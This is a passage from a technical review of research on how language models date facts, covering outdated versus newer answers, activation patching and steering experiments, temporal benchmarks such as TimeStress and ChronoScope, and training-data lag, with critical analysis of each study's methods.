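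Let $q$ be a question without a date, such as "Who is the CEO of Deutsche Telekom?". Let $a_{\text{old}}$ be René Obermann, who held the post until the end of 2013, and $a_{\text{new}}$ be Timotheus Höttges, who followed him. Let $c$ be a temporal cue, a phrase such as "As of 2015" that names a date in the newer holder's term. The model has a conflict if both of these hold:

$$\Pr(a_{\text{old}} \mid q) > \Pr(a_{\text{new}} \mid q)$$

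$$\Pr(a_{\text{new}} \mid q, c) \gg \Pr(a_{\text{old}} \mid q, c)$$

In words, the older name scores higher when the question has no date, and the newer name scores clearly higher when it has one. The experiments used a looser test than the second line suggests, counting any lead for the newer name, however small.

Multiplying token probabilities would put long names at a disadvantage, so Hossain and colleagues use the average log-probability per token. For an answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a prompt $x$, the score is

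$$s(a, x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Pr(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

An additional recovery filter is meant to exclude facts the model never learned. It keeps a record only if the newer name scores at least −3 when the question includes the date. Since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, the name's tokens must have an average probability of at least 5%.

This threshold is easy to pass. Suppose the first token of a two-token name has a probability of 0.3% and the second, given the first, has 90%. The average log-probability is about −2.96, so the name passes, yet the model would start to write it only three times in a thousand. A well-known surname that is easy to predict from the first name can raise the score above the threshold even if the model has not learned who holds the office.

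The records come from Wikidata, a public database with start and end dates for many offices. Hossain and colleagues used 8,746 changes of head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach between 2010 and 2024. Each outgoing holder had served at least 180 days, and the gap or overlap with the next holder was no more than 60 days. These checks were automatic, and a planned human check of 200 records was not finished when the paper appeared.

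Some of the records fit the description "outdated answer" poorly. One pairs Nicolas Sarkozy with François Hollande, who succeeded him as French president in 2012. The undated question is in the present tense, so neither name has been right since Emmanuel Macron took office in 2017. A model that ranks Macron first, Sarkozy second and Hollande third would still count as preferring the outdated answer. Comparing the right answer with every plausible rival, as *Inside-Out* does, would have avoided this.

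### One in eight

Hossain and colleagues tested four base models:

| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older name preferred without a date, % of all records | 53.0 | 54.4 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Records that passed the filter, % of all records | 28.2 | 39.8 | 64.6 | 66.1 |
| Conflicts, % of records that passed | 4.1 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Conflicts, number | 101 | 248 | 481 | 596 |

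Llama 3.1 had the most conflicts, so its results best support the claim that outdated answers hide newer knowledge. It preferred the older name in 54% of 8,746 records, or about 4,720. Adding a date from the newer holder's term to the question put the newer name ahead in 642 of those, and 596 of the 642 passed the filter, about one in eight of the 4,720. In most of the others, the older name stayed ahead even with the date.

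The experiment therefore supports "right knowledge, wrong answer" for only a small part of the outdated preferences it found. The model may still have known the newer fact in the other seven-eighths, since a single cue can fail for the same reasons as a single question. The filtered rate of 10.3% and the 54% have different denominators, so dividing one by the other gives the wrong share.

Many of the preferences may reflect no knowledge. Even with the date stated, Llama ranked the newer name first in only 50.5% of records, about the rate expected from chance. The benchmark contains at least two places called Fântânele, and a small model is unlikely to have learned who runs either. Guessing would also explain why the share of older names was nearly the same in all four models, despite differences in size and training.

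If a model is close to guessing, any change of wording will reverse some of its rankings. One can estimate how often this happens by counting reversals in the wrong direction, where adding a date from the newer holder's term put the *older* name ahead. The published totals imply about 250 of these for Llama, compared with 642 in the right direction. For the smallest Qwen model, the figures are about 165 and 209. If accidental reversals go both ways equally often, they could account for over a third of Llama's conflicts and most of the small Qwen's, before the filter removes any.

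They can't account for everything. Before filtering, Mistral and Llama had conflicts on 524 and 642 records, respectively. If these had fallen at random, the two models would have shared about 39, but they shared 193. Some of that overlap may come from pairs of names that are nearly tied in both models and so reverse easily. Conflicts were also most common for heads of state, at 23.5% of those records for Llama. This is consistent with conflicts depending on stored knowledge, because models learn more about presidents than about local mayors. So conflicts of this kind probably exist, at least in the larger models, but nobody knows how common they are. Hossain and colleagues warn that their rates are not estimates for real questions from users.

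### Recovering the cases that a date had already recovered

Hossain and colleagues found that putting a short date prefix, such as "In 2015:", before an undated question recovers the newer name in 61% to 81% of conflicts. They take this as evidence that the knowledge "is present, not missing".

The high recovery rate adds little evidence that the model stored the newer fact. Each conflict is in the set because the words "As of" and a date had already put the newer name ahead. Testing the same records with "In" and a date nearly repeats that selection, and using the identical cue would have given a recovery rate of 100% by definition. The evidence that the newer fact is stored comes from the selection step, which found 596 such records for Llama.

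The figure does measure how stable those cases are. Between 19% and 39% of them failed when the wording of the cue changed slightly. Someone who had reliably learned that Höttges ran the company in 2015 would still answer correctly if the cue were "In 2015" instead of "As of 2015".

A less circular test would use a prompt that differs more from the selection cue. The paper has one, an instruction to answer with the most up-to-date fact, which gives no date:

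| Conflicts in which the newer name moved ahead, % | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date prefix | 61.4 | 78.2 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| Instruction to give the current fact | 41.6 | 27.8 | 15.4 | 19.3 |
| Patching at the best layer | 72.3 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 81.6 |
| Edit along the "date" direction | 51.5 | 61.7 | 29.3 | 38.2 |
| Edit in a random direction | 25.7 | 17.7 | 24.1 | 31.2 |

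The instruction did far worse than the date prefix and, for Mistral and Llama, worse than a random disturbance of the model's internal state. This comparison is a little unfair to the instruction, because in records like the one about Sarkozy and Hollande the newer name isn't the current one. But the results give little support to the idea that the newer fact is readily available in these models and that telling them to be up to date is enough to elicit it.

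Calderon and colleagues faced a similar problem and handled it better. Their test for encoded facts asks for the same answer as their direct questions, so comparing direct and reverse questions only on encoded facts could make the direct ones seem easier. They repeated the comparison on all facts and found the same pattern. A similar check here would select conflicts with one method, such as finishing a passage, and measure recovery with another.

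### Changing the model from the inside

The last three rows of the table come from experiments on the models' internal states. A model passes text through a stack of layers, 28 or 32 in these four models, and after each layer every token has an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. In activation patching, the researchers run the model on the dated question and save the last token's state at one layer. Then they run it on the undated question and replace the last token's state at that layer with the saved one. If the newer name now ranks first, the saved state carried enough information to change the answer.

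Patching changed the ranking in 72% to 85% of conflicts at the best layer, but had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the layers. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the preference for the outdated name is located in an identifiable band of upper layers.

That result is weak evidence about where the fact is stored or where the choice is made. In the upper layers, the last token's state largely determines the next word, so swapping in the state from the dated run comes close to copying that run's answer. For Llama, the best layer was the last one, after which the model does little further computation. The selection of runs also matters again here, because every saved state came from a run in which the model favored the newer name.

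The edit is a stronger test because it doesn't copy the state of the particular question. Hossain and colleagues averaged the difference that a date makes to the internal state across many conflicts of the same type, such as those about chief executives. They multiplied this average by a chosen strength and added it to the state for the undated question. As a control, they instead added a random list of numbers with the same overall magnitude.

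In the paper's summary, the edit worked in 29% to 62% of cases and the random direction in 18% to 31%. The edit's lead over the random direction varied by model, from 26 and 44 percentage points on the two Qwen models to only 5 and 7 points on Mistral and Llama, where most of the conflicts were. The random direction reversed up to 31% of the rankings, which also suggests that many of the pairs were nearly tied to begin with.

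These figures come from directions tested on the same records used to build them. A direction built on some subjects and tested on others still worked in 32% to 54% of conflicts, though the test sets held only 32 to 87 cases. It also changed 15% to 21.5% of the answers to control questions, which had no conflict. The researchers built a second direction from the states for undated questions, subtracting the average state in conflicts from the average state where the model already preferred the newer name. It did about as well.

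The two methods also give different results about location. The same edit worked at least as well at the second or third layer, where patching had almost no effect, so we can't use patching to determine where an edit has to go.

A successful edit also does not show that the model normally relies on that direction. Elbadry and colleagues built a direction from outdated and correct answers about heads of government, then tested the effects of adding and removing it. Adding it lowered the score of the outdated name in all five models. Removing it changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2, and fewer than 10% from Mistral and Llama 3.1. Their direction was not the same as the one in the conflict experiments, but the same caution applies there, because researchers can push a model towards an answer without having found the cause of its usual one.

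### What the models actually wrote

All the results so far come from comparing the scores of two names. Hossain and colleagues also let the models write up to 25 tokens freely, and in those answers the effect mostly disappeared. On the conflicts they had set aside for testing, no method got any model to name the newer holder more than 21% of the time. With the date prefix, Llama ranked the newer name first in about 80% of conflicts but wrote it in 1%.

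The models also rarely wrote the older name when asked the undated question. They did so in at most 10% of these cases, although it had outscored the newer name in every one. Often they named no one, as in "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." In many other cases they named a third person, who could even be the current office-holder in a record like the French one.

This is partly a fault of the test, because base models are poor at answering questions in free text. A chat model would more often have given a name, but Hossain and colleagues excluded chat models because the further training could obscure what the original weights contain. Their experiment therefore shows how a base model ranks two stored names. It does not yet show a model giving a user the outdated name while the newer one is available.

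They also tried to detect conflicts automatically with a linear probe, but its AUROC was 0.47 to 0.66, close to chance. An earlier version had looked somewhat better because records about the same organization or place appeared in both the training and test data. At the main threshold, the probe detected only 3% to 23% of conflicts, and a system that edited only the questions it flagged recovered 3% to 8% of the conflicts.

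Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe to spot facts that had changed since a model's cutoff, and it reached 0.80 to 0.93. The two results are compatible, since recognizing that a football club's coach has probably changed doesn't require knowing the new coach's name. If the change came after the cutoff, the weights usually contain no newer name to recover.

For changes before the cutoff, a developer may not need a detector and could instead add a date to every question, since the date prefix left 93% to 98% of the control answers unchanged. But in the experiment, the date always came from the newer holder's term, which the researchers knew in advance.

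## How does a model use a date to choose among the answers it has stored?

Adding a date to a question helps only if it changes which stored answer has the highest probability. Researchers have tested this by varying the date and measuring the answers' probabilities, and by tracing how the year affects the model's internal states.

### The same answer under many dates

Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested 18 open models with up to 70 billion parameters on TimeStress, a dataset of about 521,000 statements built from 2,003 well-known past facts. Each statement puts a date in front of a question and its answer, as in "In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama". The dates are years, months or single days, and most are wrong for the answer.

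The researchers then compared right dates with wrong dates of the same precision. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the answer, such as "Obama", gets a higher probability after the right date. The five leading models had win rates between 72% and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaged over all 18 models, the answer's probability also fell gradually as the date moved further from the period when the answer was true. So the weights hold at least a rough record of when facts were true.

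A second measure, robustness, is much stricter. A model is robust on a fact only if the answer's lowest probability after any right date exceeds its highest probability after any wrong one. The most robust model, an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 27B, was robust on only 6% of facts, or about 10% when only whole years counted. A typical fact has 11 right dates and 74 wrong ones, which makes hundreds of comparisons, and a single odd date is enough to fail. The model therefore does not necessarily misplace the other 94% of facts in time.

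A model can make large dating errors even on facts it usually dates correctly. The researchers took facts for which a model had ranked a right date above a wrong one in at least 95% of comparisons, and examined the wrong dates it had ranked higher in the rest. They measured each wrong date's distance from the middle of the validity interval in multiples of the interval's length. Of these dates, 28% were at least one length away and 9% were at least three. For Obama's eight years in office, at least three lengths away means 1988 or earlier, or 2037 or later. A person who knew when Obama was in office might hesitate over 2008, but not over 1985.

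Models also failed to carry knowledge from one level of date precision to another. If "Obama" is wrong for all of 1998, it is also wrong for November 1998. When one of the five most robust models had a perfect score on a fact at one level, it lost that score at another level in 38% of cases. Explaining in the prompt, for instance, that years consist of months and months of days reduced this to 32%. With the questions in chat format, the rate was already 32%, and the explanation made no real difference. Some losses are expected with such a strict measure, because adding a random month or day gives the model another chance to make a mistake in every comparison.

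TimeStress never compares rival answers under the same date, so a model could get every comparison for Obama right and still answer "Trump" for 2011. A model that names the right president for every year could also fail because of an odd result for 1985. Neither measure therefore shows how often a model gives misdated answers.

### Putting a date on an event

*Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (Herel, Jirak and colleagues, 2024) tests which date a model attaches to an event. Its TimeShift test uses more than 8,000 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. The test puts a sentence such as "It is 13 April, 2022." before a headline, tries different years, and picks the one that gives the whole text the highest probability. If the year is right, it goes on to the month, and then to the day.

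The best model, the base version of Gemma 2 27B, got the year right for 55% of headlines, compared with 14% for a random guess among the seven years. When it got the year right, it also got the month right 42% of the time. When it got both right, it got the day right 9% of the time, so it found the exact date for about 2% of all headlines.

Instruction-tuned models did worse than their base versions, with 44% of years right for Gemma 2 27B. In TimeStress, instruction-tuned models mostly did better, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B was robust on nine times as many facts as its base version. The two tests use different kinds of facts and different formats, so they don't settle whether instruction tuning makes a model better or worse with dates.

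Accuracy was lowest for recent events. One reason is that most of these models have training text that ends around December 2023, while the headlines continue through 2024. The scoring method may be another reason, because the probability of the whole text includes the probability of the date:

$$\log \Pr(\text{date, headline}) = \log \Pr(\text{date}) + \log \Pr(\text{headline} \mid \text{date})$$

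A year that rarely appears in the training text starts with a disadvantage, whatever the headline says.

### Following the year through the model

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studies what the year in a prompt changes inside a model. In its example, a model should complete "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" with "Real Madrid". If the year is 2020, the answer is "Juventus".

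Each layer of a model updates the tokens' internal states in two steps. In the attention step, every token takes in information from the tokens before it. Several attention heads do this in parallel, and each has its own pattern of which tokens it reads. Then a small network called an MLP transforms each token's state separately. The model predicts the next word from the state of the last token, here "for", so information about the year has to reach that token.

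Niwa and colleagues used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and facts from 2010 to 2020. They kept only subjects for which the model answered correctly for at least two years in which the correct answers differed. Since the model can complete the sentence correctly for both years, they could study how it chooses between two stored names.

One method, attention knockout, stops certain tokens from attending to the year in a few neighbouring layers and tests whether the right answer becomes less probable. Stopping the tokens of the name from attending to the year lowered the probability, mainly in the early and middle layers. Doing the same to the last token lowered it from the middle layers onward. Blocking the rest of the relation, such as "played", made little difference. So the year enters by two routes, one through the name and the other directly into the last token.

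The researchers used activation patching to find out how the year affects the model's representation of the name. They saved the state of the name's last token in the 2010 sentence and put it in the same place in the 2020 sentence. Across the dataset, these swaps raised the score of the answer for the saved year and lowered the score of the answer for the other year. When a subject had other possible answers, their scores hardly changed.

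The state after "Ronaldo" seems to represent something closer to "Ronaldo in 2010" than to a name and a separate year. To test whether the state had just picked up a general marker for "2010", the researchers estimated the average effect of a year from other subjects and added that instead. This produced at most about a quarter of the original effect.

Attention heads then have to carry information from this state to the last token, and the wording of the relation determines which heads do so. Niwa and colleagues identified the heads whose reading of the name depended most on the relation, and removed what those heads carried from the name to the last token. This changed the model's top prediction in 52% to 67% of cases, compared with 8% to 12% for comparable heads chosen at random.

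On the direct route, the last token reads the year itself. The researchers took what it read from "2010" and inserted it into the 2020 sentence. Let $m$ be the score of "Real Madrid" minus the score of "Juventus". They measured the recovery

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{after}} - m_{2020}}{m_{2010} - m_{2020}}$$

where 0 means that the insertion had no effect and 1 means that it had the full effect of changing the year. Depending on the model, $R$ averaged roughly 0.4 to 0.5. When the researchers held the last token's MLP outputs fixed, almost nothing remained. What the last token reads from the year is thus not yet a preference for a club. The MLPs turn it into one, mostly in the upper layers.

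The two routes work in parallel. Niwa and colleagues let the model read the year along only one route, then only the other, and found that the two effects added up almost exactly to the effect of leaving both open. With only these two routes open, the year kept 69% to 90% of its full effect on the margin between the right answer and a rival. The route through the name accounted for 64% to 75% of the combined effect for questions about which office a person held, but only 20% to 46% for questions about sports teams.

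These results come from a single English template that puts the year first. The order matters because a token's state can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "Who was the US president in 2011?", the words "US president" come before the year, so their states can't include the year, and the model must use the direct route or collect the information at a later token. Putting the year first might make a question easier, but Niwa and colleagues did not test other word orders.

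They also studied only facts that the models answered correctly. Their account describes how a date selects the right answer, but we can only infer from it what goes wrong when a model gives a misdated one. Much larger models may also divide the processing differently among their components.

### Attention heads for dated facts

An earlier study looked for individual attention heads that matter for dated facts. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, removed connections inside a model one at a time to find which ones it needed for a given fact. In each of three chat models, they found one or two heads that mattered for facts with a year attached but not for facts that never change. They call these "temporal heads" and tested them by switching them off:

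| Model | Heads switched off | Probability of the right answer, dated facts, % | Probability of the right answer, unchanging facts, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 1 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 |

The effect is specific to dated facts, but not large. Without these heads, Llama 2 kept most of its ability to use the year, so other parts of the model must use it too. Two parallel routes, each involving many heads, would explain this.

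Park and colleagues report that a model without its temporal heads often picks an answer from another year, such as a different South Korean president. But the test divided the probability among people who had held the office during the period under study, so any probability the right president lost had to go to another president. The result therefore doesn't show that removing the heads would produce misdated answers rather than invented names if the model wrote freely.

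The researchers' other tests provide stronger evidence. The same heads also contributed, though more weakly, when the prompt said "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens" instead of naming a year, so they do more than respond to four-digit numbers. The researchers also saved a head's output from prompts the model answered confidently and added it to a prompt the model had failed. In one case this changed the answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was Russia's president from 2008 to 2012.

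Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, searched the MLPs instead. They used transcoders, substitutes for MLPs that split their activity into many separate features people can often interpret. In the small model Gemma 2 2B, they found 31 features that were active for every year they tested, and others specific to one year or its events, such as the coronavirus pandemic.

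The researchers then reversed the 31 general features and compared the probabilities of two answers that the model itself had given, one to a question with a year and one to a question about the latest case. For 2020, the answer to the dated question was more probable by 0.052 before the reversal, and the other answer was more probable by 0.036 after it. Reversing 31 random features left the original gap almost unchanged. A model with a weak internal signal for the year can therefore behave as if the question had no date. The researchers did not check the answers against the facts, so the experiment shows a change in how the model treats the question, not a loss of accuracy.

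### Why the wrong answer can still win

How strong does the signal from the date have to be? Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, gives a useful way to think about this. For a question $q$, a date $t$ and two rival answers $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{\Pr(A \mid q, t)}{\Pr(B \mid q, t)} = \frac{\Pr(A \mid q)}{\Pr(B \mid q)} \times \frac{\Pr(t \mid q, A)}{\Pr(t \mid q, B)}$$

The first ratio on the right is the preference between the answers when no date is given. The second is how much more strongly the date is associated with one answer than with the other. A model needn't calculate these ratios separately. But the margins that Niwa and colleagues measured are logarithms of such ratios, so each route's contribution to a margin multiplies the odds of one answer over the other.

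Gerhard Schröder was chancellor of Germany until 2005, Angela Merkel until December 2021, and Olaf Scholz after that. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model trained on text up to 2023 gives "Merkel" odds of 8 to 1 over "Schröder" when a question about the chancellor has no date. If adding "In 2001" shifts the odds towards "Schröder" by a factor of 20, "Schröder" becomes the more likely answer by 2.5 to 1. If it shifts them by a factor of only 4, "Merkel" is still more likely by 2 to 1, even though the model has stored both names and used the date.

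A wrong answer can thus win because its head start is too large or because the date has too little effect. The head start depends partly on how often each fact appears in the training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models are much more likely to recall frequent facts correctly, and that this pattern appears early in training. But *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked facts during training, concluded that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets, and that when a fact appears may also matter.

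Those two studies measured whether a model recalls a fact, not which of two rival facts it chooses. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) comes closer to testing that choice. When asked who chaired the US Federal Reserve in 2019, a model trained on news without dates named Janet Yellen, who had left in 2018. A model trained with the dates attached named her successor, Jerome Powell. The first model often ignored the year and gave whichever answer was more common or newsworthy. Part of the problem, then, is that ordinary training text often doesn't say when it was written, so a model has little opportunity to learn which answer goes with which year.

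### Training text that lags behind its cutoff

The most recent facts have another disadvantage. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which version each model predicted best. They call the date of that version the model's effective cutoff. The RedPajama model's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff was in 2019.

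Cheng and colleagues found two causes of this lag in the training data. New crawls of the web contain a lot of old text, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The software that removes duplicates also misses copies that differ slightly, so several old versions of an article can remain alongside the new one. Some older models didn't have this lag. Their developers had included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and the models' effective cutoff matched that date. The weight developers give to recent text therefore seems to affect the lag.

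The verb-tense test by van Adrichem and colleagues is evidence that at least some models have roughly the right idea of what year it is. Across 13 base models, the year at which the verbs switched from past to present was on average within about 10 months of the end of the training text. For the two OLMo 2 models, it was 2023 and 2024. These same models still mostly named outdated title-holders, which suggests that they had stored the newer names but were less likely to produce them than the older ones, even though the implied year was roughly right.

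### Setting the clock

If a model has stored newer answers but tends to give older ones, a stronger signal should make it give some of the newer ones. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama 2 70B, whose training text ends in September 2022. The test used 20,148 questions built from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Without a date, the model's answers best matched those for 2019.

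The researchers then tried to move the model to 2022. One method added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the prompt, along with five worked examples. Another, called fine-tuning, trained the model further on 5,000 questions paired with their 2022 answers, but without mentioning the year. They scored answers by the words shared with the correct one, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Llama 2 70B | Match with 2022 answers | Best match with any year from 2000 to 2023 |
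|---|---|---|
| No date | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Year and examples in the prompt | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |

Fine-tuning improved the score for 2022 by 62%. The training and test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, and the improvement was no larger for test questions that resembled the training questions, so the model must have already stored many of the newer answers. The score for the best-matching year barely moved, as one would expect if the model was switching from older answers to newer ones.

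However, the last column overstates how many answers were right for some year. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025) point out in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* that some of these questions ask for a year, and almost any year in this century gets about half credit on them. A high best match can come from such wrong answers, so it is not a count of misdated answers.

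Govindan and colleagues moved Llama 2 towards a chosen year without training it. They ran a phrase such as "the year is 2022" through the model, saved its internal states, and added them to the states for an undated question. Asked for Japan's current prime minister, the 7-billion-parameter version had named Yoshihide Suga, who left office in 2021. With the states for 2022 added, it named Fumio Kishida. Overall, the method raised scores by up to 10 points over undated questions and up to 5 over questions that stated the year. Even when a prompt states the year, then, a model can fail to use some of the answers it has stored. Hossain and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments, where adding a date shifted results towards the newer name on average but often left the older one ahead.

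Even with a signal as strong as fine-tuning, the model did not do best on the latest year. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it to different years and scored each version on its own year. The 2019 version scored highest, and the 2010 and 2015 versions also beat the 2022 version. The researchers suspect that the training data contain too little text about the most recent facts.

### Post-training can move the clock by accident

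Developers teach a base model to follow instructions using examples that date from a particular time. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on Natural Questions, a widely used question-and-answer dataset, its answers shifted towards 2017. They think this happened because much of the information in the dataset dates from around then. Ordinary instruction training didn't make the model more current either. Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 70B with such training, scored 16.2 on the 2022 answers, slightly below the base model.

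Van Adrichem and colleagues changed the dates in the training examples and got much the same result as when they put a date in the prompt. After they added 200 to every year in the instruction data, the small OLMo 2 model gave the current year as 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

Post-training could also contribute to present-day drift. Its examples presumably contain mostly answers that were current at the time, so they may teach a model to prefer current names in general. *Set the Clock* shows that fine-tuning on 5,000 examples is enough to move undated answers by several years. But Zhao and colleagues did not check whether the model fine-tuned to 2022 also began to give 2022 answers to questions about 2010, which is the test needed here.

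### One pull in two directions

Models lean towards the past when a question has no date and towards the present when it has one. Both can happen if models most strongly favour answers from the years with the most text. For Llama 2, the undated answers suggest that these years were around 2019. Unless the date in the question had enough effect to prevent it, the model would then give answers that are too old for questions about 2022 and too recent for questions about 2005.

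Some evidence supports the second half of this account. Govindan and colleagues asked Llama 2 to name heads of government in stated years between 1945 and 2020, and it generally did worst on the earliest years. That fits a forward pull, but a lack of stored knowledge about those years would produce the same scores.

The account also predicts that the wrong answers will be the most heavily covered names, whether or not they are current. In the made-up example, the same preference for Merkel produces two errors. Naming her in 2019 as the chancellor of 2001 would have been present-day drift, because she was in office in 2019, while naming her in 2023 as the current chancellor would have been an outdated answer.

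The question about 2011 can't test this prediction, because Trump is both the current president and very heavily covered. A better test would use an office whose current holder is less well known than a predecessor.

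## Do models keep to a period that a conversation has set?

The experiments described so far either put a date in the prompt or gave none. In a conversation, a user often names a year once and then relies on it. If a user asks who the US president was in 2011 and then asks "Who was the vice president?", the model has to take the year from the first question.

Atri and colleagues built a benchmark called ChronoScope to test whether models keep to a period that a conversation has set. They conclude that models often drop the earlier year and give the present-day answer even though they have learned the right one, and that this is the main kind of error. Their results do show drift to the present day, but they don't establish that it is the main error, and they are weak evidence about whether the models had learned the right answers.

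### How ChronoScope builds its questions

ChronoScope consists of 1,469,628 chains. A chain is a series of 2 to 11 questions with their correct answers, which a program assembled from Wikidata. The program took copies of the database from 2022 to 2025, picked out the facts that held on set dates, and put them into fixed sentence templates. The first question in a chain names a year. The follow-ups may omit the year, change it, or move to another person or place at the same time. There are 11 families of chains:

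| Family | Chains | What a chain asks |
|---|---|---|
| Carryover | 552,408 | Which organization Jaakko Astola worked for in 2022, then "Which organization was it a member of?" |
| Carryover-then | 324,637 | Which country Ishimsky District was in in 2022, then where it was located administratively "at the time" |
| Scope switch | 233,098 | Where Sang-Hun Jeong worked in 2014, then who the employer was in 2005 |
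| Cross-entity then | 144,618 | Who was UK prime minister in 2012, then who was deputy prime minister "at that time" |
| Multi-turn chain | 72,009 | Three to six questions, most of which omit the year |
| Temporal narrative | 30,335 | Where Elsayed M. Zahran worked in 2011, then in 2013, then in 2018 |
| Interval reasoning | 30,335 | Whether a fact stayed true throughout a period |
| Interval change | 27,655 | Whether Obama was president in 2008, then "What about in 2017?" |
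| Distinct count | 27,655 | How many clubs Messi played for before 2020 |
| Change point | 24,357 | Several questions without a year, then one that names a new year |
| Bridged | 2,521 | Who was married to the French president in 2011, then that person's occupation |

The four largest families make up 85% of the benchmark, and their chains have only two questions each.

A model can answer many follow-ups correctly without keeping to the year. Ishimsky District, for example, is in Tyumen Oblast today, as it was in 2022. The years are also often recent. In the paper's tables, all six example chains from the carryover, carryover-then and cross-entity families start in 2022. If a model's training text ends in 2023, the latest answer in that text will usually be the same as the answer for 2022.

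### What the model sees

The researchers scored only the follow-ups, because the first question states its year outright. They tested models under three conditions:

- **Gold context:** the model sees the earlier questions with the correct answers.
- **Self-conditioned:** the model sees the earlier questions with its own answers, so a mistake can affect later ones.
- **Questions only:** the model sees just the current question.

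A system prompt told every model to use the conversation and, if an earlier question had set a period, to "keep that same time scope unless it is explicitly changed". Under that instruction, a follow-up question that names no period can't reasonably be read as a return to the present. The prompt also asked for the answer with no explanation, which left little room for writing down related facts first, a step that helped models recall answers in experiments by Gekhman and colleagues.

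To measure drift, the researchers recorded the answer for 2025 wherever Wikidata had one. Let $D$ be the set of follow-ups for which this present-day answer $p_t$ differs from the correct answer $g_t$, and let $\hat{y}_t$ be the model's reply. Then

$$\text{Drift} = \frac{\text{number of follow-ups in } D \text{ with } \hat{y}_t = p_t \text{ and } \hat{y}_t \neq g_t}{\text{number of follow-ups in } D}$$

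For the question about the vice president in 2011, $g_t$ is Biden and $p_t$ is Vance. The reply "Vance" counts as drift. "Kamala Harris" is also misdated but counts only as an ordinary error.

### The scores

Atri and colleagues tested six open models and three proprietary ones. Here are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, and for OpenAI's GPT-4, which the paper calls ChatGPT-4:

| Model and condition | Follow-ups correct | Last question correct | Whole chain correct | Drift |
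|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, gold context | 0.306 | 0.387 | 0.089 | 0.042 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, self-conditioned | 0.188 | 0.286 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, questions only | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| ChatGPT-4, gold context | 0.441 | 0.516 | 0.061 | 0.163 |
| ChatGPT-4, self-conditioned | 0.294 | 0.353 | 0.015 | 0.215 |
| ChatGPT-4, questions only | 0.192 | 0.164 | 0.012 | 0.292 |

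Both models did best when they were given the correct earlier answers, but they still got most follow-ups wrong. ChatGPT-4 drifted less when it had more reliable context, as one would expect if the conversation was keeping its answers in the right year. But Qwen drifted more with the correct conversation than with none, as did the other five open models.

This is probably because many follow-ups make no sense alone. A model can't give the present-day answer to "Where did they work?" without knowing who "they" are. The proprietary models' figures are therefore puzzling, since ChatGPT-4 supposedly gave the present-day answer to 29% of the eligible questions without seeing the conversation. Among the follow-ups printed in the paper, only those in the cross-entity family name their subject. Perhaps the templates repeat the name more often in the rest of the benchmark.

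If a question makes sense alone, a present-day answer is hardly an error, since a question with no year is normally about the present. Past-tense wording suggests an earlier time but not which one. The drift figures for the questions-only condition therefore can't show that a model failed to keep to a period, because the prompts didn't set one.

### How much of the error is drift?

Atri and colleagues call present-day answers the dominant error across all models and conditions. In gold context, though, every model gets more than half of the follow-ups wrong, and no model's drift is above 0.226.

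These two figures have different denominators. Drift covers only the follow-ups in $D$, and the paper doesn't give accuracy for those alone. For drift to explain most of the errors in $D$, the error rate there would have to be less than twice the drift. ChatGPT-4 would need to answer more than 67% of these follow-ups correctly, and Qwen more than 92%, but their overall accuracies were 44% and 31%. The follow-ups in $D$ are probably harder than average, since they concern facts that have changed. If accuracy in $D$ equalled overall accuracy, drift would account for about 29% of ChatGPT-4's errors there and 6% of Qwen's.

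The paper sometimes describes drift instead as the share of wrong answers that match the present-day answer. If the published numbers were calculated that way, drift makes up 16% of ChatGPT-4's errors and 4% of Qwen's, which is even further from a majority.

Drift could still be the most common type of error, but the researchers didn't classify the other errors. A reply marked wrong might be an invented name, a name from another past year, a repetition of the previous answer, or the right answer in a form the marking program didn't recognize.

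The measure also misses some replies with the same cause. GPT-4 first came out in 2023, so the period it treats as the present is earlier than 2025. If it names someone who was in office in 2023 but had left by 2025, it may have replaced the conversation's year with its own present, but the reply doesn't count as drift. The gap is wider for small models, which van Adrichem and colleagues found often name an older title-holder even when asked for the latest one. So the true rate at which models abandon the period could be higher than the drift figures, but the results don't show by how much.

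### The lowest score comes with a stated year

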